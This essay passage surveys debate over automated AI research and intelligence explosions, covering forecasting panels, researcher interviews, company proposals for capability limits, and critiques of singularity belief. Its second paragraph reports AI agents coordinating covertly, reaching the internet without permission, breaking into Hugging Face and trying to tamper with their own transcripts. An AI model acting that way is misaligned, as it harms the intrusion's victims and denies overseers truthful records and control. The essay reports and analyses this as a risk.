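Opinion had moved far by September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic joined Chan and others in a paper that estimated how fast automated research might accelerate and treated Good's idea as a matter for urgent government action. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity, so their signatures did not commit their employers.

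Chan and colleagues fear that capabilities will outrun society's ability to adapt, that people will lose control of AI systems, and that whoever leads will escape the usual checks on power. To illustrate the first danger, they note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. For the second, they cite an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

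The same paper gives reasons why the effects might be milder. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and new technologies would still need experiments and supply chains. The paper proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

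On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed, in OpenAI's name, limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both for these limits and for continuing to build AI. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

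Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It misses the effects of reinforcement learning and is a poor fit for a limit "relative to people". Even small language models of a few years ago predicted the next word better than people did, so a model can beat people on perplexity without being more capable than they are. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. That test is more useful, but it would need its own measure.

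Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on the same day. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait would lengthen a three-month model generation by about 15 percent and make a one-day generation fifteen times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows a company more as its progress speeds up, but this one applies only to Anthropic.

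### What 25 researchers said

Public statements come from people who want to make them, so Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked for a wider range of opinion in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits.

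Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason they gave was that it would make every other AI risk arrive sooner. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Many interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, thought that choosing good research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

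Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly for their own use. Under a stricter classification, 20 researchers gave a clear answer about systems that could speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

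These numbers do not measure opinion in the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, and the 14 percent who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not. Ten participants were recruited through personal contacts or recommendations, some through a training programme in AI safety. The interviews are more informative about how workplaces differed. Company researchers said that they regularly discussed self-improving AI and that their managers encouraged this. One academic said that anyone who raised such themes risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

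### The slower forecasts

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives dates as well as opinions. It includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

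In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when human-level AI would arrive, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panelists were asked when most of them would agree that a commercial system could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen before 2039 and a 75 percent chance before 2065. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 percent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

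The panel's milestone is well short of superintelligence because the machine only has to beat the 90th percentile, not the best. But it is still a severe test, since a single occupation that cannot be automated is enough to fail it. AI could take over AI research years earlier. However, anyone who thinks superintelligence would follow within months of automated AI research cannot easily accept both 2028 for that step and 2050 for the panel's milestone. The forecasts therefore do disagree, largely about what happens after AI research is automated.

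Some of the panel's near-term forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected the best AI system to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. In the earlier report, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6 percent a year, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026. This early success is a reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are too late, though it does not refute the forecast, and progress in fields where results can be checked may reveal little about the last occupations to be automated.

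### Religion, ideology and self-interest

Sociological critics ask why people believe in the singularity. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both he found dissatisfaction with the present world and the promise of a new one, where people would live in perfected bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, minds copied into machines take the place of the resurrected dead. Geraci also thought that such promises helped robotics win money and prestige. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan cites Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people with beliefs he finds preposterous.

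The early texts offer much support for Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic writing. Under the heading "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky hoped for "life without bound, without end". But he also accepted that this future might be unattainable, and insisted that the singularity was a natural event that people would have to bring about with technology. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts came from data on computing. The comparison fits later writers less well, since many of them expect disaster and ask for audits. Apocalyptic writing has always included disaster, so a defender of Geraci could argue that the comparison still holds, but it explains less about either hope or dread if it fits both.

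In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize the race to build general AI on political grounds. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements, and through them the race, to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the race harms marginalized people and concentrates power, while talk of safety and benefit to humanity helps its leaders avoid accountability.

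The Extropian mailing list and Thiel's investments show that the personal links are real. The TESCREAL label is less helpful in explaining what people now want, since Yudkowsky wants to ban superintelligence, Altman wants to build it within limits and Kurzweil wants to merge with it. The origin of an idea also does not decide whether it is correct. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of the mathematics of correlation while promoting eugenics, and the formulas still work. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that does not depend on history. They recommend building systems for defined tasks because engineers can test those, while nobody knows how to test a system that is supposed to do everything.

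The charge of self-interest is the easiest to understand. A company that says its product may soon outthink humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful, and shared limits would restrain its rivals too. Landymore treats Altman's alarm as close to satire because Altman runs one of the companies responsible. Altman and Brockman reply that OpenAI has already made a sacrifice by pausing work on its most capable models in September, and that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. Self-interest also cannot explain why Good, who had nothing to sell, reached similar conclusions. Skeptics can be self-interested too. An academic in the interviews described a culture where anyone who isn't criticizing seems not to know enough, which rewards doubt whether or not it is justified.

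A speaker's motive affects how strongly their statement counts as evidence. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an executive would announce that superintelligence is near if it were true, and an 80 percent chance if it were false. The announcement should then raise a listener's odds by only an eighth. If the chances for an independent expert were 90 percent and 20 percent, the same statement should multiply the odds by 4.5. The executive's motive makes the announcement very weak evidence that superintelligence is near, but doesn't make it evidence that superintelligence is far off. Motive has no effect on an argument that listeners can check for themselves, such as the condition for growth to become infinite.

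Much of the evidence about automated research is not yet open to such checks, because the companies hold the data. The suspicion of self-interest is therefore a good reason to want outside auditors to examine the figures. Chan and colleagues recommend this among other measures, and almost all of the 25 interviewed researchers favoured more transparency of some kind.
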